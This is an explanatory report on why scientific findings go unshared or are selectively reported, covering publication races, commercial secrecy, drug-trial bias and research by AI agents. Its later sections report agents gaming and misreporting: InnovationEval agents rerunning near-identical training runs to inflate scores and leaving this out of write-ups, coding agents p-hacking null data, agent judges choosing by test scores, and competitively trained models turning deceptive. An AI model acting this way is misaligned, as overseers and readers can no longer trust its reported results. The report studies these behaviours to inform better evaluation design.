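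The comparison would be misleading if better teams usually won. Hill and Stein found that winners were hard to predict, since low-ranked teams sometimes beat high-ranked ones, and they adjusted for observable differences between teams. But they could not assign victory at random, so some of the penalty may reflect unmeasured differences in ability.

Reputation also affected how readers divided the credit. A high-reputation laboratory received 65% of the citations when it beat a relatively unknown one, but a low-reputation laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the team it had beaten. Being scooped also reduced citations to scientists' later work, by 34% among novices and 16% among veterans.

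Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the risk and cost of being scooped after submitting a paper.

| Question | Scientists' estimate | Measured in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing the paper after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

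Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the share of citations lost gives a rough measure of the danger. The scientists' estimates imply that a submitted paper would lose about 16% of its citations on average, while the archive figures imply a loss of less than 1%. The scientists were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their estimates with only the races most like the situation in the survey.

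Much secrecy may therefore rest on an exaggerated fear, and better information about real races could reduce that secrecy with little effort. But the measured risk may be low partly because scientists keep findings secret. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said that they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication, so competitors had little to copy. The 3% figure also covers only the last few months of a project. A team that reveals a partial result a year earlier takes a different risk, closer to the one in the two-step race.

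Teams scooped after collecting data but before uploading a structure had time to adapt. They took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams scooped later, which delayed publication. Losing also pushed them to do more than repeat the winning result. They tended to add further structures, write more about what the protein does and use the winner's findings in their own analysis.

### Competition and the quality of results

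Competition can also damage findings that scientists do publish. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who must decide how long to work on a project before publishing. The scientist chooses the time m that maximises

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

Here P is the project's potential, or how important a successful result would be. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but at a diminishing rate. π is the chance of finishing first, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of credit for first and second place. The factor e^(−rm) discounts credit that arrives later. Extra time improves Q but reduces π. Important projects attract more competitors, so under this model scientists will rush them most and do them least well.

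Testing this requires a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how the project turned out. Hill and Stein predicted each structure's citations from facts researchers knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. To measure quality, they used the archive's scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so authors can't inflate them.

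Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists completed the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein's results suggest that competition is at least partly responsible for the link between high potential and low quality in protein structures. Important proteins might be harder to work on, but adjusting for complexity made little difference. Hill and Stein also examined structural-genomics researchers, who have weaker reasons to race. These researchers receive federal funding to deposit a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. The link was weaker in this group, though it should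 have been just as strong if difficulty were the whole explanation.

Hill and Stein found more direct evidence in a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers in several fields worked faster and did fewer quality checks on projects they believed were more competitive. This suggests that fear of a rival can change behaviour whether or not the rival exists, which makes the scientists' exaggerated estimates more worrying.

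Later teams usually recovered most of the lost quality, but they nearly always needed a new experiment to improve a structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these replications, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The first team could have done the same work more cheaply by slowing down.

Rushing also limits what readers learn, but in a different way from withholding. A team that skips a check has no result to disclose, so even complete access to its records would not show whether the finding would have passed. An audit can reveal that the check was skipped, but someone must then run the check to find out.

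### Rivalry between agents

The two-step race could apply to AI agents even though they have no careers, because it requires only that rewards depend on who finishes first and that behaviour responds to rewards.

That response can be as simple as a learning rule Heesen considers, called probe and adjust. A scientist usually repeats the previous policy but occasionally tries another at random, keeping the new one if it earns more credit and going back if it earns less. When rewards satisfy Proportional Credit, a group that follows this rule learns to share and keeps sharing most of the time, provided its members experiment rarely enough.

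Conversely, if the partial result in the two-team example is worth less than half the final one, hiding it yields more on average whatever the rival does. Learners that keep whichever policy yields more would then settle on hiding, without having to understand the game, want recognition or intend to deceive anyone. Training that rewards high scores partly resembles this rule, because it strengthens behaviour that scored well. It could therefore produce secrecy between agents even if no designer asked for it.

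Designers create the necessary rivalry in several ways. If a leaderboard ranks agents only by their final scores, an agent earns nothing for a useful partial result, so c is zero. The same is true if the operator keeps only the best-scoring agent. Rivalry increases when agents share a budget and the best performer gets more computing time, because an agent that helps a rival may lose the means to continue its own work. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents from different institutions to compete for laboratories and funds, so some of this rivalry could arise without a leaderboard.

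The rewards can also remove the conflict. Several copies of an agent working for one operator have no reason to race if each receives the whole group's score. Chen and colleagues' system had a leaderboard, but the shared forum and its code snapshots left an agent little opportunity to benefit from a scored method while keeping it secret. Agent communities with their own rules for awarding credit can reward sharing itself. None of these arrangements prevents a race between operators, who may connect their own agents to one another and disclose nothing to outsiders.

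Speed could make that race more secretive. In the two-step model, a team needs more credit for partial results as its advantage grows, so an organisation with much faster agents would be the hardest to persuade to share. But faster agents also shorten the delay that secrecy causes. If an agent needs only a day for each step, hiding partial results delays the final result by about six hours on average instead of three months. Such a short delay might do little harm to outsiders if the winner then publishes everything, though the duplicated computing would still be a waste.

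*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides experimental evidence that competition can change what language models tell people. El and Zou optimised models to compete for an audience's approval in three simulated settings. The models became more successful, and more of their output became deceptive or harmful.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in the content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
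| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. Operators therefore can't assume that adding a sentence about honesty to an agent's task will cancel the effect of competitive training.

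El and Zou show that optimising for approval can make models less truthful, which is closer to misstatement than to secrecy. Their experiment does not measure whether agents withhold discoveries, because the models were trying to persuade an audience and had no experimental findings to share with rivals or withhold from them. The result would apply most directly to a research agent rewarded in training when readers preferred its report to a competitor's. Readers might prefer a persuasive report even if it left out the failed runs.

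A direct test could use the two-step race. An experimenter would give two equally capable agents private workspaces, a shared board and a research task with a useful intermediate result. The reward for posting the intermediate result first could range from nothing to the full value of the final result. The logs would record when each agent solved the first step and whether it posted the solution before starting the second. Agents that maximise their own expected scores should switch from hiding to sharing when the reward passes half the value of the final result. Agents that post even when the reward is zero would be sharing for a reason outside the credit model, such as their training or the wording of the task.

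The experimenter could also adapt Hill and Stein's survey by telling some agents that a rival is close to finishing and others that they are working alone. If the agents that hear about a rival post less or run fewer checks, an operator could reduce the problem by leaving the competition out of the instructions. If hearing about a rival makes no difference but the scoring rule does, the operator would have to change the scoring rule.

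## Commercial secrecy, from drug companies to AI developers

A company that can sell a finding may have a reason to keep it secret even when no rival is close to publishing it. In the surveys of life scientists, commercial activity was the most consistent predictor of withholding, but the surveys could not show how commercial interests lead to it. Research on synthetic biology, drug trials and the human genome shows this more clearly.

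### Patents, contracts and trade secrets

Patents cover only new inventions, so an inventor who describes an invention publicly before applying can lose the right to patent it. McLennan and Maslen (2025) interviewed 15 synthetic biologists and seven commercialisation professionals in Australia for *“Open science” meets commercial realities*. Australian law gives inventors 12 months to file after a disclosure, but one university's commercialisation office still wanted its researchers to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patent process. A technology transfer professional explained that once the university has filed, the researchers are "free to go and publish".

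A sponsor's control can last longer. One scientist said that the contract for a commercial project barred the team from sharing anything without approval. Trade secrets can be kept indefinitely. Another scientist gave the example of a company that uses well-known gene-editing methods to make a cell strain that produces a particular chemical. The company would keep the strain's details secret because only a competitor would need them. The interviewees broadly agreed that synthetic biologists share basic tools and findings but keep applications secret.

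In practice, it was hard to tell which findings were commercially valuable. A technology transfer professional wondered whether a university should never share a result because it "could have value". This uncertainty leads people to withhold findings that turn out to have no commercial value. Research agents could make the problem worse, since an organisation with thousands of findings that cost little to produce may keep them all secret rather than pay someone to assess each one.

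The interviews suggest that secrecy depends more on a scientist's current job than on personal conviction. One interviewee, who worked for both a university and a start-up, described having "a split personality" on the subject. Twenty-two interviews are too few to show how common any of this is.

### Antidepressant trials

To sell a medicine in the United States, a drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. It must specify its methods in advance and later submit the results with the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these records with the journal articles available to doctors, covering 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

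| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of the full set of trials positive. The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's view all highlighted a favourable result that was not the trial's planned main outcome, and nine left out the main outcome.

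Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, which measure the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. The drugs still did better than placebo across all the trials, so the published results overstated a real benefit.

The study could not establish whether sponsors and authors failed to submit the missing trials or journals rejected them. Editors' preference for positive results could explain many of the unpublished trials. It is a less obvious explanation for the nine articles without a main outcome, although authors may have rewritten those articles to please editors. The commercial motive is therefore an inference, although the selective reporting itself is well documented.

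Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journal articles matched the FDA's conclusions for all 15 positive trials and for seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials of the older drugs. They overstated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10. Requirements to register trials and report their results, introduced in 2005 and 2007, may have helped, but four drugs are a small sample. Five of the eight negative trials that were unpublished or misreported were of one drug, vilazodone. None of those five appeared in a journal, although both of the drug's positive trials did.

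Researchers who ask companies for missing data seldom get it. *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data* (Wolfe, Gøtzsche and Bero, 2013) reports interviews with 32 researchers who had written systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the trials on a question. They described drug companies as rarely responsive. Representatives of several companies told one reviewer that their studies were too poor to analyse. Another reviewer had "no doubt" that companies deliberately hid unflattering data in reports of several thousand pages. This was an opinion about motive, and a colleague found such reports easy to navigate after learning their standard structure. An agent's logs could pose the same problem, because readers may be unable to find the part that matters even if a company releases everything.

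### The genes held by Celera

Secrecy can slow other people's research even when it is partial and temporary. The public Human Genome Project posted its gene sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company formed in 1998 to sequence the genome faster, published its own draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them, and companies needed a licence for commercial use. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though it was public knowledge that the Human Genome Project would sequence the same genes by 2003.

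Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first, about 6% of all known genes. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 scientific papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

This simple comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public project had first targeted genes with known medical value. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was freed. The genes freed later soon attracted as many new papers a year as the rest. But scientists still knew less about what those genes do at the end of the decade, as if the year of research lost to the extra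 restrictions was never made up. Across several methods, Celera's conditions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

Celera used contracts to restrict the use of data that nobody else yet had. This fits Cohen and Walsh's explanation that possession matters more than patents. Williams points to the cost and difficulty of negotiating licences. A developer could have a similar effect by publishing an agent's discovery but requiring a licence to use it.

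The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera, because competition from a company seeking profit may have produced the whole genome sooner. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003. Williams suggests that a single payment could have rewarded Celera and put its genes in the public domain. AI developers also spend heavily on agents because they expect a return, so a rule that made them give away every finding might lead to fewer findings.

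### Whose motive it is

The commercial motive to withhold findings belongs to the developer that sells a research agent or the operator that uses it, since the agent itself owns no shares and earns nothing from a licence. The same agent could work for a university that publishes everything and a drug company that publishes very little, and a test of the agent's honesty would not measure this difference.

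The agent may still help its owner withhold findings. An operator can tell it to leave certain results out of a public paper, and a developer could train it to protect the company's interests. In El and Zou's experiment, models trained to increase sales became more deceptive, which suggests that commercial pressure can also influence a model without an instruction to withhold. A remedy has to start with what the company wants or rewards, because that is the cause in each case.

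Companies could keep findings more completely secret with agents than with human scientists. Scientists need publications for their careers, which gives them a reason to resist an employer who wants to keep findings secret. Some university researchers in McLennan and Maslen's study ignored or bypassed their commercialisation offices. A company that replaces scientists with agents loses employees who might have argued for disclosure.

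### What AI developers have published and held back

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics has unusually exact dates for discovery and release. On 18 October 2026, one of its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, about how waves focus. The next day OpenAI had a version that the proof checker Lean could verify. The company then asked outside experts how to handle the result, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). They advised immediate release, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October. The consultation is enough to explain the eight-day gap. OpenAI announced two other results the same day, so it may also have wanted a larger announcement, but the dates alone cannot establish that.

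One of those results, on Yang–Mills theory, took much longer to reach other scientists. Physicists use this mathematical framework to describe the forces inside the atomic nucleus. 张 (2026) reported in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that OpenAI's model proved on 9 September that a quantum version of the theory exists, and that the company completed the formal verification on 16 October. On 26 October OpenAI announced the result without releasing the proof. It had given the material to a committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, who wanted to check it first.

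In its statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee promised to release the Lean proof once the physicists had confirmed that its definitions matched the standard ones. By then mathematicians were pressing for publication, as Lausson (2026) described in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held, 77 days after the model had found the proof and 30 days after the announcement.

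The committee had a scholarly reason for the delay, and its check was useful. Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to support OpenAI's claim. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but found that it did not properly credit earlier work. They concluded that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. Because physicists had not yet agreed on a policy, they released the remaining material, marked as unassessed.

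The announcement came 47 days after the proof. Formal verification took 37 of those days, and a company has good reason to check such a claim before making it. Commercial timing may also have contributed to the delay, but the published record isn't enough to separate its effect from that of caution.

OpenAI has disclosed much less about its methods. On 6 October it released results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that it supplied the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. OpenAI may have left out the other prompts because competitors could learn from them, or just because it thought few readers would want them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's later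 manuscripts "raw research data", though in an experimental science raw data would normally include failed attempts.

A dispute over a discovery by Anthropic's agents also depends on undisclosed details of the work. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September, as The New York Times reported, that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

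The two findings could be similar because both groups searched the same kind of data, and nothing in these accounts shows that Anthropic used the Copenhagen work. The full record of the agents' instructions and searches would be the best evidence of how much people guided them. Even if the suspicion is unfounded, scientists who fear that a developer will learn from their conversations may stop telling its models about unpublished results.

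The evidence about Google DeepMind concerns papers by human researchers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made publication harder and placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with a rival's. The company said it remained committed to contributing to research. These accounts come from unnamed insiders, but they are more direct evidence of motive than OpenAI's dates. The embargo resembles a delay for a patent, because the paper eventually appears. Blocking an unfavourable comparison would be selective reporting, closer to what happened to the antidepressant trials.

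Developers sometimes state a competitive motive openly, as Anthropic did when it explained its redactions to METR's assessment.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California, New York and the European Union have adopted disclosure rules for developers of the most capable AI models. The rules concern the models' risks, and none requires a company to publish a scientific discovery just because an AI agent made it.

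| Rules | What the public receives | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Information about the developer's safety framework and models | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
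| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Summaries of safety documents where these are needed to manage systemic risks | Full safety frameworks and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

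An agent's finding can still fall under these rules if it concerns a model's safety. If an agent at a Californian developer discovers that an unreleased model can help someone build a biological weapon, the developer may have to include this in its summary of catastrophic risks for state officials. But SB 53 gives the developer no general duty to tell anyone if the agent discovers a new enzyme or finds that a promising training method makes no difference.

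SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets, and information that would endanger security, from the documents they publish. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the complete version for five years.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI argues that transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards is "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to understand how AI drives research inside the laboratories. It reported that it now had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The disclosure was voluntary, so the company chose which measurements to publish and could stop publishing them.

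### Delayed and tiered release

Some findings could hurt people if everyone received them at once. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The work could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but it might also help someone make a pandemic virus. That December an American advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Only people with a legitimate need would receive the full papers.

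This proposal for tiered release, in which some readers receive more than others, failed because nobody had set up a system for deciding who qualified or for stopping the details from spreading. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that it would be too difficult to create one in time and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised manuscripts in March and dropped its objection. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. If developers want tiered release for agents' dangerous findings, they will need to choose the recipients and agree on the rules before agents produce any.

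Software security has a more settled practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, giving them time to write and distribute a fix before attackers learn about it. The finder usually sets a deadline, often 90 days, and then publishes the details even if the maintainers have done nothing. Without a deadline, a company might neither fix the flaw nor tell the public about it.

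Agents could strain this practice. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI announced that an automated pipeline had found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each flaw could let a user with limited access gain greater control of a computer. The pipeline also generated patches, which saves maintainers some work, but they may need more time to review hundreds of patches than a deadline designed for one flaw allows.

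Privacy can justify restrictions too. An agent that analyses medical records may copy patients' details into its logs, and those logs should not go into a public archive. The operator could still publish the result and let an auditor inspect the logs under supervision. In most cases where secrecy is justified, only part of the finding needs to be withheld, such as a patient's identity, the recipe for a virus or the details of an uncorrected flaw. The exceptions are findings where just knowing that something is possible would help an attacker.

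A company can also give safety as its reason for withholding a finding when it mainly wants to protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders who cannot inspect the finding cannot tell the difference. This is the best argument for letting an independent overseer see more than the public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes one such arrangement. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's models and safeguards from inside, in a secure environment. The protocols provide for resolving disputes and for a delay before the assessors publish. Such access would help with agents' discoveries only if it covered research results as well as model safety.

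The antidepressant trials show the risk of relying on overseers alone. The FDA had the results of all 74 trials when it decided whether to approve the drugs, but 23 of those trials were missing from the journals doctors used to choose treatments. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner and colleagues had to rely on copies of the FDA's reviews that other researchers had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Doctors could not ask about the missing trials because they did not know how many had been run.

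## Unreported null results and best-of-many reporting

Null results also go unreported in the social sciences, where researchers usually have no drug to sell. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) measured this using Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. The programme has a record of every experiment it ran, so Franco and colleagues could follow 221 of them and see which ones went unreported.

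Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null results, and strong results were 40 points more likely to be published. The main loss therefore came before any journal made a decision. Researchers published only about 20% of the null results and never wrote up about 65%. Nearly six in ten of the null results they did write up were published, close to the rate for strong results. Journals may still have been biased, since researchers probably wrote up the null results they thought most likely to be accepted.

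Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen had given up because they believed it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given it a lower priority and moved on to other projects. The other two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using data from smaller and less representative samples.

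The two causes in these answers might not apply equally to agents. Writing a paper takes a person weeks that could go to a more promising project, whereas an agent can draft one in minutes. But most of the researchers were responding to what they expected journals to reward, and an agent's scoring system or instructions can also favor some outcomes over others. Agents can also easily repeat an experiment many times, which gives them more results to choose from.

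### The arithmetic of selection

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. A single test of an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 5% chance of looking significant. For n independent tests, the chance that at least one looks significant is

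1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 64% for 20 tests.

Machine-learning experiments compare scores more often than p-values, but selection works the same way. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and its scores vary from run to run only by chance, following a normal distribution. The best run will still score well above the average. The last column of the table assumes a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

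| Tests or runs | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 | Average position of the best run | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 standard deviations above the mean | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 standard deviations above the mean | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 standard deviations above the mean | 5.0 points |

An agent that reports only its best run can produce a misleading result after just a few attempts, because the first few reruns inflate the score the most. Going from one run to five adds 2.3 points to a useless method's expected score, while going from 20 runs to 100 adds only 1.3.

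If the agent reported all 20 runs, readers could see that the method's true effect is close to zero, because the average of 20 runs has a standard deviation of only 0.45 points. Readers also need the number of tests to set a stricter significance threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 20 gives a threshold of 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive across the 20 tests to about 5%.

Tests in real analyses are seldom independent. Two measures of the same people's income tend to rise and fall together, so 20 related tests are usually less likely to produce a false positive than 20 independent ones. But an analyst can benefit from selection without running many tests. Someone who plots the data, notices a difference among teenagers and then tests only teenagers has run only one test, but would have chosen another group if the data had looked different.

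### Selection built into research agents

Luo and colleagues tested whether two research agents select experiments based on their results. They invented a task for the test, because a good result on a public benchmark could have meant only that the underlying model had seen the answers in training. In the task, a program must sort strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares.

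The two systems were Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, which uses the branching search described earlier. In both, a language model evaluates the completed experiments and selects one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the selection relied on test scores.

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training set, compare versions on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version handles new data. If they choose the version by its test score, luck inflates that score, as it does the score of the best run in the table, and it is no longer a fair estimate.

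Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 research projects, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They then copied each group of five and reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system judged both versions of every project ten times, making 200 choices from the original scores and 200 from the altered ones.

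| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A judge that ignored test scores would have made about the same choices in both conditions. Both systems changed their choices, The AI Scientist much more than the other. It chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores almost half the time. A careful judge might avoid a model that does well in validation and badly on the test, because it may contain an error. That could justify some of the changes, but it would not explain choosing the experiment with the worst scores so often.

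Luo and colleagues also looked for three other kinds of bias and did not find them in the form they expected:

- Neither system trained on the test data. To check this, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which put a ceiling of about 80% or 70% on honest accuracy. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, but Luo and colleagues traced its excessive scores to datasets that it had cut down or generated itself.
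- Neither system chose the more flattering of two equally valid measures of accuracy. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported that measure alone in all 20 runs, including the ten where it made the result look worse.
- Neither system favoured datasets on which its own method did well. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist did lean towards easier datasets when it could see the best previous scores, and the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

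The negative findings count against a general tendency to make results look better than they are. The bias that Luo and colleagues did find came from a design decision to show test scores to the model choosing between experiments. Developers could remove the opportunity for this bias by hiding the scores until the choice is final.

Both systems are now old. Luo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code for The AI Scientist because its original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was deprecated in August 2025. The percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would choose, but any system that shows a judge the test scores still gives it the opportunity to choose based on them.

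### Reruns in InnovationEval

InnovationEval, a more recent test from the research organisation Epoch AI, found best-of-many reporting in much stronger models. It measures whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

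Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had to beat a strong existing baseline with a new method, using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it also slowed training. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% to account for the slowdown, and the gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

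Both agents reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance variation raise the score of a method that did little. Both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

The write-ups disclosed very little of this. Fable 5's mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some of the metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both described their methods in detail but didn't make clear that those methods contributed little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups said nothing directly untrue, and that the problem was what they omitted.

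Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Fable 5's remark about fishing is hard to attribute to confusion, but a single remark doesn't explain every rerun. Whatever the cause, a person had to go through the agents' work and subtract the gains that came from luck, which removes much of the benefit of automating the research.

Some of Anthropic's automated researchers also resubmitted unchanged models, but a later scan of the records detected the resubmissions. In InnovationEval, the inflated scores were in the agents' final submissions.

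The newer models that Epoch AI tested had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they left out different things. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but did not mention SDPO or say it had built on earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to the score.

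InnovationEval covers one research problem and a handful of models, so it can't show how often agents report the best of many runs. The problem was also very difficult, and agents that found a real improvement would have had less to gain from reruns. Similarly, the researchers Franco and colleagues followed nearly always wrote up strong results. Selective reporting is most likely to matter when the honest report would be a null result, so tests on easy problems may miss it.

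### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Scientists also use agents to analyse data that people have collected. In a survey by Lyttelton and colleagues in early 2026, one in five quantitative social scientists said they regularly used coding agents, which can read files and write and run programs. Among economists the share was 39%. An analyst with a large dataset can p-hack, which means trying different outcomes, groups or statistical models until a p-value falls below 0.05.

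Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether agents do this by giving them data from simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any measured outcome. The trials had 2,000 participants at four sites, with half the participants assigned to the programme at random. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured after six and twelve months. The prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study and let the agent choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the statistical model.

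An analyst who chose one test before seeing the data would have reported a significant result about 5% of the time. Four frontier agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 54%, and GPT-6.1-Sol had a rate of 88%.

The number of outcomes explains much of this. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each once and reporting the best would give a significant result 60% of the time. Agents with rates of 88% or more probably also varied other choices, such as which participants to include.

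The prompt asked for something compelling, though it did not tell the agents to p-hack, and an agent could reasonably treat a null result as a failure to do the task. The high rates therefore measure how agents respond to an ordinary but badly worded request. They don't show that the same agents would hide a null result if the operator asked whether the programme raised employment after twelve months.

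Some agents tried to correct their results for the number of tests. Gunsilius and colleagues found that these corrections did not solve the problem, because an agent had already looked at the data when it decided which tests to count. Specifying the whole analysis in advance, as in registration, would solve it, but operators often use agents to explore.

Gunsilius and colleagues therefore use a property that human analysts lack, which is that an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. After the agent reports an analysis with p-value p, their procedure draws many smaller samples from the same data and runs the chosen analysis on each. It sorts the samples into those where the result looks at least as significant as the original and those where it looks less so. Fresh copies of the agent then receive the samples with the original prompt, and the procedure counts how often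 they choose the same analysis again. If a₁ is that frequency in the favourable samples and a₀ the frequency in the others, the corrected p-value is

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value doesn't change. But suppose the agent reports p = 0.03, and the copies choose the same analysis in 60% of the favourable samples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant.

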